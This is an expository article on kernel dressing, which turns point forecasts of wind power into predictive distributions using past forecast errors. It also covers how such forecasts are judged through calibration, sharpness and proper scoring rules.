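# Kernel Dressing of Point Forecasts with Conditional Forecast-Error Distributions

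## From a single-number forecast to a probability distribution

Kernel dressing turns a point forecast, which gives a single number for a future quantity, into a probability distribution over the values that quantity might take. The forecaster adds each of the method's past errors to the current forecast and smooths the results into a continuous distribution. The distribution is conditional if the forecaster uses only errors from situations similar to the current one, or gives those errors more weight. Its width and shape then change with the circumstances of the forecast. The method grew out of economic forecasting, but much of the later work concerns wind farms, whose owners often have to sell their output a day ahead, when it is still hard to predict.

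### What the single number leaves out

Suppose a forecaster expects a wind farm to run at 0.40 of its capacity at noon tomorrow. That figure is usually an estimate of the average outcome, given today's information. The forecast could be 0.40 on a day when output is almost certain to be close to that value, and also on a day when a weather front due around noon could leave the farm almost idle or almost at full power.

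A producer selling into a market has to tell those days apart, because being wrong in one direction usually costs more than being wrong in the other. On the Nordic exchange Nord Pool, as Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson describe in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts* (2013), producers commit by noon to the energy they will deliver in each period of the next day. A producer who then falls short buys the difference at a price no lower than the day-ahead price, and a producer with a surplus sells it at a price no higher. Write $c_{short}$ for the expected loss per unit of shortfall and $c_{surplus}$ for the expected loss per unit of surplus. Raising the bid slightly costs $c_{short}$ per unit if output ends up below the bid, and saves $c_{surplus}$ per unit if output ends up above it. The two effects balance at the bid for which

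$$P(\text{output below bid})=\frac{c_{surplus}}{c_{short}+c_{surplus}}.$$

If a shortfall costs three times as much as a surplus, the best bid is the level that output has a one-in-four chance of falling below. This rule assumes that the producer is too small to move prices and that penalties do not depend on its own output. A point forecast does not provide the level this rule requires, yet Zugno and colleagues found that most wind producers bid the point forecast, and that system operators were reluctant to accept bids far from it.

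California's grid operator, CAISO, buys reserves a day ahead in case net load, meaning demand minus solar and wind output, departs from its forecast. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024), CAISO collects past load, wind and solar forecast errors between the day-ahead and real-time markets. From these it estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the net-load error for every hour, which become the downward and upward reserve requirements. For 8 September, CAISO's *Daily EDAM Report* (2026) on its extended day-ahead market lists the energy forecast plus the upward requirement and the energy forecast minus the downward one. These two values form a 95% interval around the point forecast.

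### The vocabulary and a worked example

Kernel dressing builds the distribution from forecast errors, where each error is the observed value minus the point forecast. For a wind farm, a positive error means more power than forecast. Errors generally grow with lead time, the time between issuing the forecast and the moment it refers to. Pinson and Kariniotakis (2010), in *Conditional prediction intervals of wind power generation*, therefore keep a separate sample of errors for each hour ahead. Once a sample is full, each new error replaces the oldest.

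A quantile is a value that the outcome will fall below with a given probability. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles, so the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles bound a central 80% interval. The predictive density describes the whole forecast distribution as a curve, and the area under the curve over any range is the probability that the outcome falls in that range.

Suppose the forecast is 0.40 and the archive holds five errors for this lead time: −0.15, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.20. (Five is far too few in practice; Pinson and Kariniotakis use 300 per sample.) Adding each error to the forecast gives five possible outcomes, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, each with a probability of one fifth. This is already a predictive distribution, though all its probability falls on five values. Its mean is 0.41 rather than 0.40 because the past errors average +0.01. The method has tended to forecast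 slightly low, and adding the errors corrects for that.

The producer whose shortfalls cost three times as much as surpluses can choose a bid directly from the five outcomes. The bid is the lowest outcome with at least a quarter of the probability at or below it, which is 0.35. If a surplus of 0.01 of capacity costs one unit and a shortfall of 0.01 costs three, bidding 0.35 costs an average of 14 units over the five outcomes, while bidding the point forecast costs 17.

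The ends of the distribution are less satisfactory. The 80% and 90% intervals both run from 0.25 to 0.60, because none of the five errors gives a value outside that range. Any output below 0.25 gets a probability of zero, which is implausible.

Kernels fill these gaps. A kernel is a small probability curve sitting on a data point. Here each one is Gaussian, the bell curve of the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That width is the bandwidth, $h$. Averaging the kernels over all $n$ errors $e_i$ around the forecast $\hat y$ gives the density

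$$f(y)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{y-\hat y-e_i}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is the standard normal curve. At $y=0.40$ the five outcomes lie 3, 1, 0, 1 and 4 bandwidths away. The standard normal curve has heights of 0.0044, 0.2420, 0.3989, 0.2420 and 0.0001 at those distances. They add up to 0.8874, and dividing by $nh=0.25$ gives a density of about 3.55. A density is not itself a probability and can exceed 1; the probability of an output between 0.39 and 0.41 is this height times the width of the range, or about 7%.

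Further to the right, the curve drops to about 1.1 near 0.53, then climbs back to about 1.6 at 0.60, where the one large error is. The probability of an output below 0.20 is now about 3% instead of zero.

Smoothing also widens the distribution. Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, prove that the variance of the smoothed curve equals the variance of the points under the kernels plus the square of the bandwidth. In the example that is 0.0134 + 0.0025 = 0.0159, so the standard deviation rises from about 0.116 to 0.126. With a bandwidth of 0.10 it would be 0.153, the density at 0.40 would fall to about 2.6, and the hump at 0.60 would disappear. Five errors are too few to tell whether that hump is a real feature of the forecasting method or the result of one bad day, so the choice of bandwidth determines whether it appears.

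### Three things called a kernel

In the example, the kernels are placed on the errors to smooth the error distribution. The literature on this topic also has two other uses of "kernel", so it is worth checking which one a writer means.

Kernels can also sit on the conditions, where they determine how much each past error counts. Suppose the five errors came from days when the point forecast was 0.55, 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50 respectively. A forecaster who wants errors from days like today centres a kernel on today's 0.40, with a bandwidth of, say, 0.10, and reads off a weight for each past day. The weights come to 11.5%, 35.4%, 0.4%, 31.2% and 21.5%, where before each error had 20%. The error of exactly zero, from a day when the forecast had the farm close to idle, all but vanishes, and the mean outcome moves from 0.41 to 0.42. This second bandwidth has nothing to do with the first. It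 measures how far apart two forecasting situations may be before one stops being informative about the other, and on its own it still leaves five separate points. A forecaster who uses both kernels gets a smooth conditional density,

$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,\frac{1}{h}K\!\left(\frac{y-\hat y-e_i}{h}\right),$$

in which $x$ stands for today's conditions and the weights $w_i(x)$ add up to one.

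The remaining use is in weather forecasting. An ensemble is a set of alternative forecasts for the same moment, usually from runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. Bröcker and Smith shift and rescale the members, place one kernel on each, and describe the result as "a sum of bumps". If five members were at 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 and needed no shifting, the arithmetic and the curve would be the same as in the worked example, but the interpretation would be quite different. The five centres would be five possible outcomes for tomorrow, and their spread would change with the weather from day to day, whereas an archive of errors gives much the same spread every day unless the forecaster conditions on something. The bandwidth would represent the error that remains in a single member.

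### Where the method came from

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the basic procedure in 1971 as a way of putting limits around economic forecasts. Gardner (1988) describes their steps in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*: fit a model to the early part of a series, forecast from there, record the errors against the later values, refit the model with one more observation, and repeat to the end of the data. The procedure required no theory about how the series arose, but it took a great deal of computing, and Gardner wrote that it was so tedious that nobody appeared to have applied it since.

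Gardner's shortcut estimates the spread of a model's errors at each lead time from the data used to fit the model. When Gardner assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution, intervals meant to contain 95% of later values contained only 79.1% of them, across 111 series from a forecasting competition. Replacing the normal distribution with Chebyshev's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution with a finite variance, raised the figure to 95.8%. But the improvement came from widening the intervals from about 2 standard errors on each side to about 4.5, not from better knowledge of the errors.

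Part of the problem is that a model fits the data it was tuned on better than data it has never seen. Williams and Goodman avoided this by using only errors on unseen data. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, later supplied the theory. If the behaviour of the series does not drift over time and the model always uses a fixed-length window of past data, the quantiles of the past errors converge on the true ones. The intervals then have the right coverage on average, even if the model is poor. In their simulations and exchange-rate tests, intervals for up to ten steps ahead held up fairly well with samples of more than 120. Because the guarantee holds only on average, intervals can still be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on turbulent ones, which is why so much of the later work has gone into conditioning.

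The term "dressing" comes from weather forecasting. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, use it for surrounding a single forecast with its historical error statistics, then extend the method to every member of an ensemble. Pinson and Kariniotakis adopted the term for wind power but traced their own method to Williams and Goodman.

### What every version assumes

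All of these methods assume that past errors are representative of future ones. Pinson and Kariniotakis acknowledge this and add that the resulting intervals may be only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. In their example, a farm's recent forecasts were all for low output, where errors are small, so intervals based on them will be too narrow when the forecast moves into the middle of the range, where errors are larger. The method can also give impossible values. If the five errors from the worked example are applied to a forecast of 0.05, the error of −0.15 implies an output of −0.10, which no wind farm can produce.

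Conditioning weakens the assumption that past errors resemble today's, but does not remove it. Errors from similar past situations must still resemble today's, and the forecaster has fewer of them to work with. Ensemble forecasts also rely on this assumption, because the width of the kernel around each member has to be estimated from the ensemble's past performance.

Some past errors have little to do with the forecast. When a network operator orders a wind farm to cut its output, or some turbines are down for maintenance, the gap between forecast and measurement reflects those decisions rather than the wind. Pinson and Kariniotakis suggest scaling the intervals to the capacity actually available. CAISO (2026) excludes certain periods from its reserve calculations because its regression is deliberately sensitive to extremes, which also makes it sensitive to faulty data. But reserves exist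 to cover extreme errors, and a rule that excludes unusual-looking data too readily will also exclude some of those errors.

Forecasters who accept the assumption still disagree about how to build the distribution. Some argue that it is enough to resample errors made under similar conditions, and that smoothing only adds a bandwidth to estimate. Others prefer to smooth with kernels, so that each error also informs the estimate for nearby outcomes and conditions, which matters most where data are sparse. Advocates of ensemble dressing object that errors around a single forecast reveal little about how predictable a particular day will be, so they put a kernel on every member of an ensemble instead. A fourth group puts calibration first. They want a procedure whose intervals contain the outcome at the stated rate by construction, whatever model produced the forecast, and only then seek narrower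 (sharper) distributions.

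## How a predictive distribution is judged

Each of these approaches produces a whole distribution for noon tomorrow, but only one value will be observed. Suppose the 80% interval ran from 0.25 to 0.60 and the farm produced 0.22. The forecast may have been poor, or this may have been one of the one-in-five days on which a good 80% interval misses. One day is not enough to tell, so forecasters judge the method over hundreds or thousands of past cases. They want stated probabilities to agree with observed frequencies (calibration) and the distributions to be narrow (sharpness).

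### Counting outcomes below each quantile

The simplest check of calibration takes one quantile at a time. Collect $N$ past forecasts of, say, the 10% quantile at one lead time, and count how many outcomes fell below them:

$$\hat a(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{y_t<\hat q_t(\alpha)\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the nominal proportion (0.10 in this case), $\hat q_t(\alpha)$ is the forecast quantile, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the outcome $y_t$ is below that quantile and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated method, the observed proportion $\hat a(\alpha)$ is close to $\alpha$. A reliability diagram plots the observed proportions against the nominal ones for a set of quantiles, so the points for a calibrated method lie near the diagonal. Some authors plot only the difference between the observed and nominal proportions, since a gap of one percentage point is hard to see on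 a scale from 0 to 100.

If 14% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 86% below the 90% quantile, the distributions are too narrow. Checking only interval coverage can miss errors in the individual quantiles. If 5% of outcomes fall below the interval between these two quantiles and 15% fall above it, the interval has the right 80% coverage, but both ends are too low. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, therefore insist on checking each end separately. The wind producer whose best bid is the 25% quantile needs that quantile to be accurate, which correct interval coverage does not guarantee.

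A related check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. This is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome, $p_t=F_t(y_t)$, where $F_t$ is the cumulative form of the predictive density. If output lands on the forecast's 30% quantile, the PIT value is 0.30. If the method is calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read departures from a flat histogram. A U shape usually indicates that the distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in the tails. A hump in the middle indicates that they are too wide, and a slope indicates bias. The reliability diagram shows the same information in cumulative form.

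### How much of a deviation is noise

Even a perfect method will miss the diagonal by a little, because the test record is finite. With $N$ independent cases the observed proportion has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}.$$

For the 10% quantile and 1,000 cases, the standard error of the proportion of observations below the quantile is about 0.95 percentage points. An observed proportion of 14% would be more than four standard errors from 10%, and the method would clearly have failed.

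Wind forecasts are rarely independent, though. A forecaster who issues a 42-hour forecast every hour has about 1,000 cases after six weeks, but neighbouring cases share most of their weather. If a front arrives three hours late, many consecutive forecasts miss together. Suppose the correlation between one hour's hit and the next hour's is 0.82 and decays geometrically at longer lags. The variance of the observed proportion is about ten times larger than it would be for independent cases, so the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3 points, which makes 14% unremarkable.

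Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, account for serial correlation and limited record length when judging calibration. They transform the PIT values into a normally distributed series, estimate its correlation over time, and generate 1,000 artificial series that have the same correlation but are calibrated by construction. The spread of observed proportions across these series shows how far a perfectly calibrated method could deviate from the nominal proportions in a record of that length. They draw this spread on the diagram as a "consistency bar" for each quantile.

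In simulations with 400 correlated cases, 90% bars that assumed independence contained the observed proportion 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the quantile and the pattern of correlation. Bars that accounted for the correlation contained it 83% to 91% of the time. The method requires a judgement about how far back in time the correlation reaches, and underestimating this makes the bars too narrow.

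They then applied the bars to 42-hour forecasts of western Denmark's total wind output over three separate periods. In one period, the quantiles between 45% and 80% looked miscalibrated but all lay inside their bars. In another, the quantiles from 10% to 55% fell outside their bars, so the miscalibration was real. The bars were widest in the period with the most forecasts (800, against 600 in each of the others) because its errors were the most strongly correlated.

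A formal test does not avoid the difficulty. The usual chi-squared tests assume independence and take calibration as the null hypothesis. As Pinson, Møller and colleagues point out, failing to reject that hypothesis is inconclusive. With a short record, the tests will fail to reject it for almost any method.

### Calibrated overall, wrong in each class

A method can pass all of these checks and still give bad intervals nearly every day. Suppose a forecaster ignores the power level and puts an interval of the same width around every forecast. Half the forecasts are for low power and half for medium power, and the errors are normal and about twice as spread out at medium power. The width that gives 90% coverage overall then covers 99% of outcomes at low power and 81% at medium power, so neither group has the stated 90% coverage.

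If the forecaster gives each group its own 90% interval, the low-power intervals shrink, the medium-power ones grow, and the average width falls by about 5%, so sharpness improves.

Gneiting and colleagues use a more extreme example, which they take from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. In their simulation, each day's outcome is normal with mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation of 1. The mean $\mu_t$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution and represents everything that can be known about the weather in advance. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$ and issues exactly the distribution of the outcome. Hamill's forecaster picks one of three students at random to make each forecast. One centres the distribution half a standard deviation too high, another centres it half a standard deviation too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes it 30% too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but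 the mistakes cancel so well that the observed proportions differ from the nominal ones by at most 0.32 percentage points. The PIT histogram over 10,000 simulated days is practically flat.

Sorting the days by which student was on duty would expose the problem, because 22% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile for the student who aims too high. For wind power, the equivalent is to sort the forecasts by lead time and power level, since errors depend on both, and draw a separate reliability diagram for each class. Pinson, Møller and colleagues use ten classes of predicted power, each with the same number of cases. Classes of equal width would have left very few cases at high power, because at their wind farm the lowest tenth of forecasts lay below 1.5% of capacity and the highest tenth ran from 53% to 95%. Sorting this way showed that one method with an average bias of 0.2 percentage points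 overall was up to 16 points out for some quantiles in the second-lowest class.

Splitting the cases into classes makes the estimates noisier, so fine classes need a long record. With ten classes, each has a tenth of the data, and standard errors are about three times as large. If 1,000 overlapping cases were equivalent to 100 independent ones, each class might have the equivalent of ten, and the standard error of coverage at the 10% quantile would be 9.5 percentage points.

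The classes must also be based on what the forecaster knew at issue time. Picking out stormy days from the measurements makes even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. In the simulation above, when the outcome is 3, a high value, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contain it only about 58% of the time. Selecting days with high outcomes also selects days on which the unpredictable part of the outcome happened to be large and positive. Sorting by *predicted* output avoids this, because the prediction cannot depend on the unpredictable part.

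Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, generalizes this by defining a forecast as calibrated with respect to some body of information if it equals the true distribution of the outcome given that information. It follows that the hit indicator minus the nominal probability, $\mathbf 1\{y_t<\hat q_t(\alpha)\}-\alpha$, must have zero correlation with anything the forecaster knew at issue time, such as the class of predicted power or the wind direction in the morning's weather forecast. The list of such conditions is endless, so an analyst can check calibration against some of them but never all.

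### Sharpness, and why climatology is not enough

For central intervals with nominal coverage $1-\beta$, the usual measure of sharpness is the average width:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\hat q_t(1-\beta/2)-\hat q_t(\beta/2)\right].$$

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. It doesn't make a forecast good on its own, because a forecaster could get an average width of zero by issuing the point forecast as a certainty. The average also hides variation from day to day, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution of widths. Comparing widths between classes of predicted power helps assess resolution, the ability of the forecasts to distinguish more certain situations from less certain ones.

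Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecast, as climatology shows. The climatological forecast is the distribution of all past observations, issued unchanged every time, so a wind producer who relied on it would submit the same bid every day of the year. Yet it is calibrated overall, whatever the lead time, as long as the climate and the wind farm stay the same. In the simulation its 90% intervals covered 90.7% of outcomes, against 90.0% for the ideal forecaster, but they were 4.65 wide where the ideal ones were 3.29. The difference in width would be larger if more of the variance were predictable, since half of it in that simulation is unpredictable even for the ideal forecaster.

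It is a good benchmark for just this reason. Any method that uses today's information ought to beat it, and the margin is a natural measure of how much the information was worth. Pinson and Kariniotakis express it as a skill score,

$$100\times\frac{\mathrm{Sc}_0-\mathrm{Sc}}{\mathrm{Sc}_0},$$

where $\mathrm{Sc}$ is the method's average score and $\mathrm{Sc}_0$ is climatology's. Zero means no better than climatology, and 100 means perfect forecasts. Climatology also illustrates the point about correlation: on hourly wind speeds from the Horns Rev offshore farm, its PIT values stayed positively correlated for up to 24 hours, even though it was calibrated by construction.

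### Scores that combine the two

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The versions below are penalties, so lower is better (some wind power papers reverse the sign). A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by issuing the distribution they believe the outcome follows. Average width is not proper, because forecasters can lower it by issuing a narrower distribution than the one they believe.

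For a single quantile the proper penalty is the quantile score,

$$\mathrm{QS}_\alpha(\hat q,y)=\left(\mathbf 1\{y<\hat q\}-\alpha\right)(\hat q-y).$$

At $\alpha=0.25$, each unit by which the outcome falls short of the quantile adds 0.75 to the score, and each unit by which it exceeds the quantile adds 0.25. These penalties have the same three-to-one ratio as the wind producer's costs, so the quantile scores for bids of 0.35 and 0.40, which are 0.035 and 0.0425, are the average losses worked out earlier on a different scale. For a user with known and constant costs, the quantile score at the $\alpha$ that matches those costs is proportional to the money lost.

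The interval score, which the decision theorist Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, is the sum of the scores of an interval's two ends, multiplied by $2/\beta$. It equals the width of the interval plus $2/\beta$ times the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. For a 90% interval, each unit of miss adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same for the whole distribution:

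$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

In the integral, $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, and the score integrates the squared difference between $F$ and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. In the other form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS also equals twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, so it is an average loss over users with every possible ratio of costs.

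Suppose the predictive distribution consists of the five outcomes from the earlier example, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, and the farm then produces 0.50. The five values lie 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 away from 0.50, an average of 0.13. The average distance between two draws from the distribution, counting cases in which both draws are the same value, is 0.128, and half of that is 0.064. The CRPS is therefore 0.13 − 0.064 = 0.066. A point forecast has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is the absolute error, which is 0.10 for the forecast of 0.40. Both scores are in shares of capacity, and the difference between them, 0.034, is the improvement from dressing on that day.

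The logarithmic score, which weather forecasters also call ignorance, looks at the density $f$ in one place only:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=-\ln f(y).$$

The logarithmic score needs a smooth density, so it can't be computed from five separate points. With the kernels of bandwidth 0.05 from the earlier example, the density at 0.50 is about 1.42 and the score is −0.35. Negative scores are normal because densities can exceed 1. Halving the density at the outcome always adds 0.69 to the score, whether the density falls from 3 to 1.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

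The score therefore heavily penalizes a forecast that all but ruled out the outcome. If the farm produces 0.05, the density there is about 0.0005 and the score is 7.5. If the farm produces nothing, the score rises to 12.0, while the CRPS of the five points rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. An outcome with a density of exactly zero gives an infinite log score, which makes the average infinite regardless of the scores on other days.

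The log score's severity affects how a forecaster tunes the method. Widening the bandwidth from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the score for an output of 0.05 from 7.5 to 2.1 and worsens the score for an output of 0.40 by only 0.32. One bad surprise therefore outweighs about seventeen ordinary days on which the narrower kernels did better. Gneiting and colleagues say the log score "lacks robustness" and prefer the CRPS, since a single faulty measurement can decide a comparison under the log score. A grid operator who holds reserves against rare events might reply that a forecast that gave the event almost no probability deserves its poor score. Bröcker and Smith tune with the log score but give climatology a small weight in the forecast. If climatology has a density of 1.5 near 0.05 and gets a weight of 5%, the score for that outcome falls from 7.5 to about 2.6.

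### Calibration first, or the best score

Forecasters still disagree about how to choose between two methods. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Pinson, Møller and colleagues also put calibration first for wind power, treating it as a requirement and sharpness and resolution as the source of a forecast's value. They do so mainly because a miscalibrated forecast pushes every decision in the same direction. A producer who asks for the 25% quantile and receives the 35% quantile will bid too high day after day. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen go further and say that, strictly, forecasts that fail the calibration check should not reach decision-makers.

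Tsyplakov would simply pick the method with the best average score under a suitable proper rule. A proper score already weighs miscalibration against sharpness, and perfect calibration may be out of reach in practice. Tsyplakov also constructs a series that looks like pure noise to the usual tests, although each value is largely predictable from the one before through a tangled formula. Checks of the PIT would approve the constant forecast. A comparison of scores would reveal at once that a forecaster who knew the formula did far better. (Someone has to propose the formula first, of course, so the example shows the power of scores only when there is a good rival to compare.)

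Part of the quarrel has a mathematical answer. Let $G_F$ be the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issues $F$. For any proper penalty, the expected score splits into

$$E[S(F,Y)]=E[S(G_F,G_F)]+E[d(F,G_F)],$$

where $S(G_F,G_F)$ is the penalty that $G_F$ expects to receive if it is correct, and $d$, which is never negative, is the extra penalty for issuing $F$ when the truth is $G_F$. The first term measures how spread out the forecasts would be after perfect recalibration, and the second measures miscalibration. A forecast with $F=G_F$ is called autocalibrated, meaning that users can take it at face value, and its second term is zero. Among autocalibrated forecasts, then, the sharpest one and the one with the best score are the same, as long as the score itself supplies the measure of sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*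 (2020) arrives at the same equivalence. Extra information also helps in the expected way: according to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), a better-informed autocalibrated forecast is on average at least as sharp as a less informed one.

The equivalence fails if calibration means only a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues describe how to construct a counterexample. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 on odd days and 0.01 on even days. A forecaster can instead issue variances of 0.52 and 0.13, with shapes chosen so that the PIT histogram is exactly flat. That forecaster is sharper on average than the ideal one but overconfident on every odd day. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) still listed as an open question which kind of calibration would make the ideal forecaster the uniquely sharpest.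 Autocalibration is a good answer in theory, but checking it requires many outcomes for each distinct forecast, and a method that conditions on today's situation may never issue the same distribution twice.

With real forecasts, the two rules can favor different methods. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The first was a dressed point forecast of the simplest kind, which took the latest observed wind speed as the forecast and dressed it with the method's 19 most recent errors. The second was a standard autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values of the series and assumes normal errors. The third switched between weather regimes and used measurements from nearby towers.

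| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value, dressed with 19 errors | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive model | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching model | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

Dressing clearly helped the simple forecast, whose mean absolute error was 1.61 m/s before dressing. The dressed forecast was also better calibrated than the autoregressive model, whose PIT histogram had a hump in the middle and whose 50% intervals were too wide. A strict rule of calibration first would favour the dressed forecast, but the autoregressive model had the better CRPS overall and in six of the seven months. The regime-switching model beat both. Verkade, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating predictive hydrological uncertainty by dressing deterministic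 and ensemble forecasts*, found a similar split on the Rhine and the Meuse. Dressed single forecasts were generally more reliable, dressed ensembles were sharper, and the ensembles did slightly better across a range of scores.

Two considerations favour the score for ranking methods. First, a rule that admits only calibrated methods needs a yes-or-no answer on calibration, and the consistency bars show that the data rarely provide one. A method with a short or strongly correlated test record passes easily because its bars are wide. Second, Pinson, Møller and colleagues, who put calibration first, note that a forecaster can often repair calibration afterwards by adjusting the quantiles, but cannot add sharpness or resolution this way. If so, miscalibration is a weak reason to discard a method that is otherwise better informed, and it would be more sensible to recalibrate the method on separate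 data and score it again.

Calibration matters more when the forecasts will be used, and how much more depends on the user. A small producer with stable, known costs can choose a forecast by its quantile score at one level, because that score already includes the cost of any miscalibration there. A system operator who must hold enough reserve to cover 95% of departures from the forecast needs that coverage in all conditions, so a better average score does not make up for intervals that cover only 85% on windy afternoons.

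## The case for resampling past errors made under similar conditions

Pinson and Kariniotakis call their version of dressing adapted resampling. They designed it to be added to whatever forecasting system a wind farm already runs, so it needs only that system's past forecasts and the power output that followed. The point forecast can come from a physical model of the site, a statistical model or an average of several models. An operator who replaces the forecasting model can keep the dressing as it is, although the old model's errors stay in the archive for a while unless someone reruns the new model over past dates.

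### Why the method assumes no error shape

A normal distribution describes wind power forecast errors poorly, though it would be simpler to use because only its mean and width need estimating. The cause is the power curve, which relates wind speed to output. An error of 1 m/s in the wind forecast hardly matters when the wind is too weak to turn the blades or already strong enough for full power. At speeds in between, the same error can shift output by a large share of capacity.

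*Spatio-temporal correction targeting Nysted Offshore. Probabilistic forecasts* (Tastu, Pinson and colleagues, 2011) shows that the distribution of observed outputs varied with the forecast at Nysted, a 165.6 MW Danish offshore farm. When the forecast was 48–50% of capacity, the distribution was roughly bell-shaped around the forecast. When the forecast was below 2% or above 96%, the outputs were less spread out and concentrated near the closest limit of the farm's output range.

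When the forecast is low, most outcomes fall slightly below it and a few fall far above it. The point forecast estimates the mean, which those few large outcomes pull above the median. A central interval leaves equal probability above and below it, so it contains the median but may not contain the mean. In an example from Pinson and Kariniotakis, some of the narrower intervals exclude the point forecast, which could not happen with a normal distribution centred on the forecast.

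Some assumed shapes are less crude than the normal distribution. A censored normal, for instance, moves any probability beyond the physical limits onto the limits. Pinson and Kariniotakis did not test adapted resampling against any assumed shape in 2010, because they considered that Pinson's 2006 doctoral thesis had already established that it was better than normal and beta distributions. Yet a year later Tastu, Pinson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study comparing methods that assume a shape with methods that don't for wind power. Their best model at Nysted assumed no shape, but it was a form of quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each quantile. Its performance therefore supports avoiding an assumed shape, but not adapted resampling in particular.

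### From an archive of errors to a set of quantiles

Each time a new hourly power measurement arrives, the method compares it with every forecast made for that hour, from 1 to 43 hours ahead. Each comparison yields one error, as a share of capacity, which replaces the oldest in the sample for its lead time. The method therefore adapts without refitting when the errors change with the seasons or with improvements in the point forecasts.

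If each lead time had only one sample, made up of the 300 most recent hourly errors, it would cover twelve and a half days, and after a calm fortnight it would contain almost nothing but small errors. Pinson and Kariniotakis therefore divide forecasts into ranges of predicted power and keep a separate sample for each range. Errors from medium-power forecasts made before the calm spell then stay in their sample until newer medium-power errors replace them.

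The samples then refresh at different speeds. A range that contains one forecast in ten takes 3,000 hours, or about four months, to collect 300 errors.

*Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* (2017) objects that a plain collection of historical errors should not be called a forecast interval, because real uncertainty estimates depend on variables such as the forecast wind speed or output. The objection is fair for unconditional dressing, but adapted resampling answers it by using separate error samples for different values of such a variable.

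Ranges with sharp borders would make the intervals jump at the borders. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for forecasts from 0 to 0.20 of capacity and 0.12 in the next range. If both samples were roughly normal, which real errors at low power are not, a forecast of 0.199 would get a 90% interval of about ±0.08, and a forecast of 0.201 would get one of about ±0.20.

The method avoids the jump by letting neighbouring ranges overlap. Each range becomes a fuzzy set, meaning a forecast can belong to it to some degree between 0 and 1. If the overlap runs from 0.15 to 0.25 and membership changes linearly, a forecast of 0.175 belongs to the lowest range to degree 0.75 and to the next to degree 0.25. Dividing each degree by the sum of the degrees gives the weights $w_i$, which here are also 0.75 and 0.25.

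The forecaster then draws 225 errors at random from the low-power sample and 75 from the next one, putting each error back after drawing it, so that some errors appear more than once and others not at all. The 300 drawn errors are then sorted. The 5% quantile is the fifteenth smallest, and the forecaster reads the other quantiles off the same list. The whole procedure is repeated 50 times, which gives 50 slightly different values for each quantile. Their average, added to the point forecast, is the quantile that the forecaster issues:

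$$\hat q(\alpha)=\hat y+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat F^{(b)}\right)^{-1}(\alpha).$$

Here $B$ is the number of repetitions and $\left(\hat F^{(b)}\right)^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of the errors drawn in repetition $b$. In the example, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the errors are about −0.115 and +0.115, so the 90% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.29. It is wider than an interval based only on the low-power errors (0.08 to each side) and narrower than one based only on the errors from the next range (0.20 to each side).

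Quantiles from resampled errors cannot cross, because the 10% quantile of any sorted list is no higher than the 15% quantile, and averaging over 50 lists preserves that order. Quantile regression fits each quantile's equation independently, so for an unusual forecast its 10% line can end up above its 15% line.

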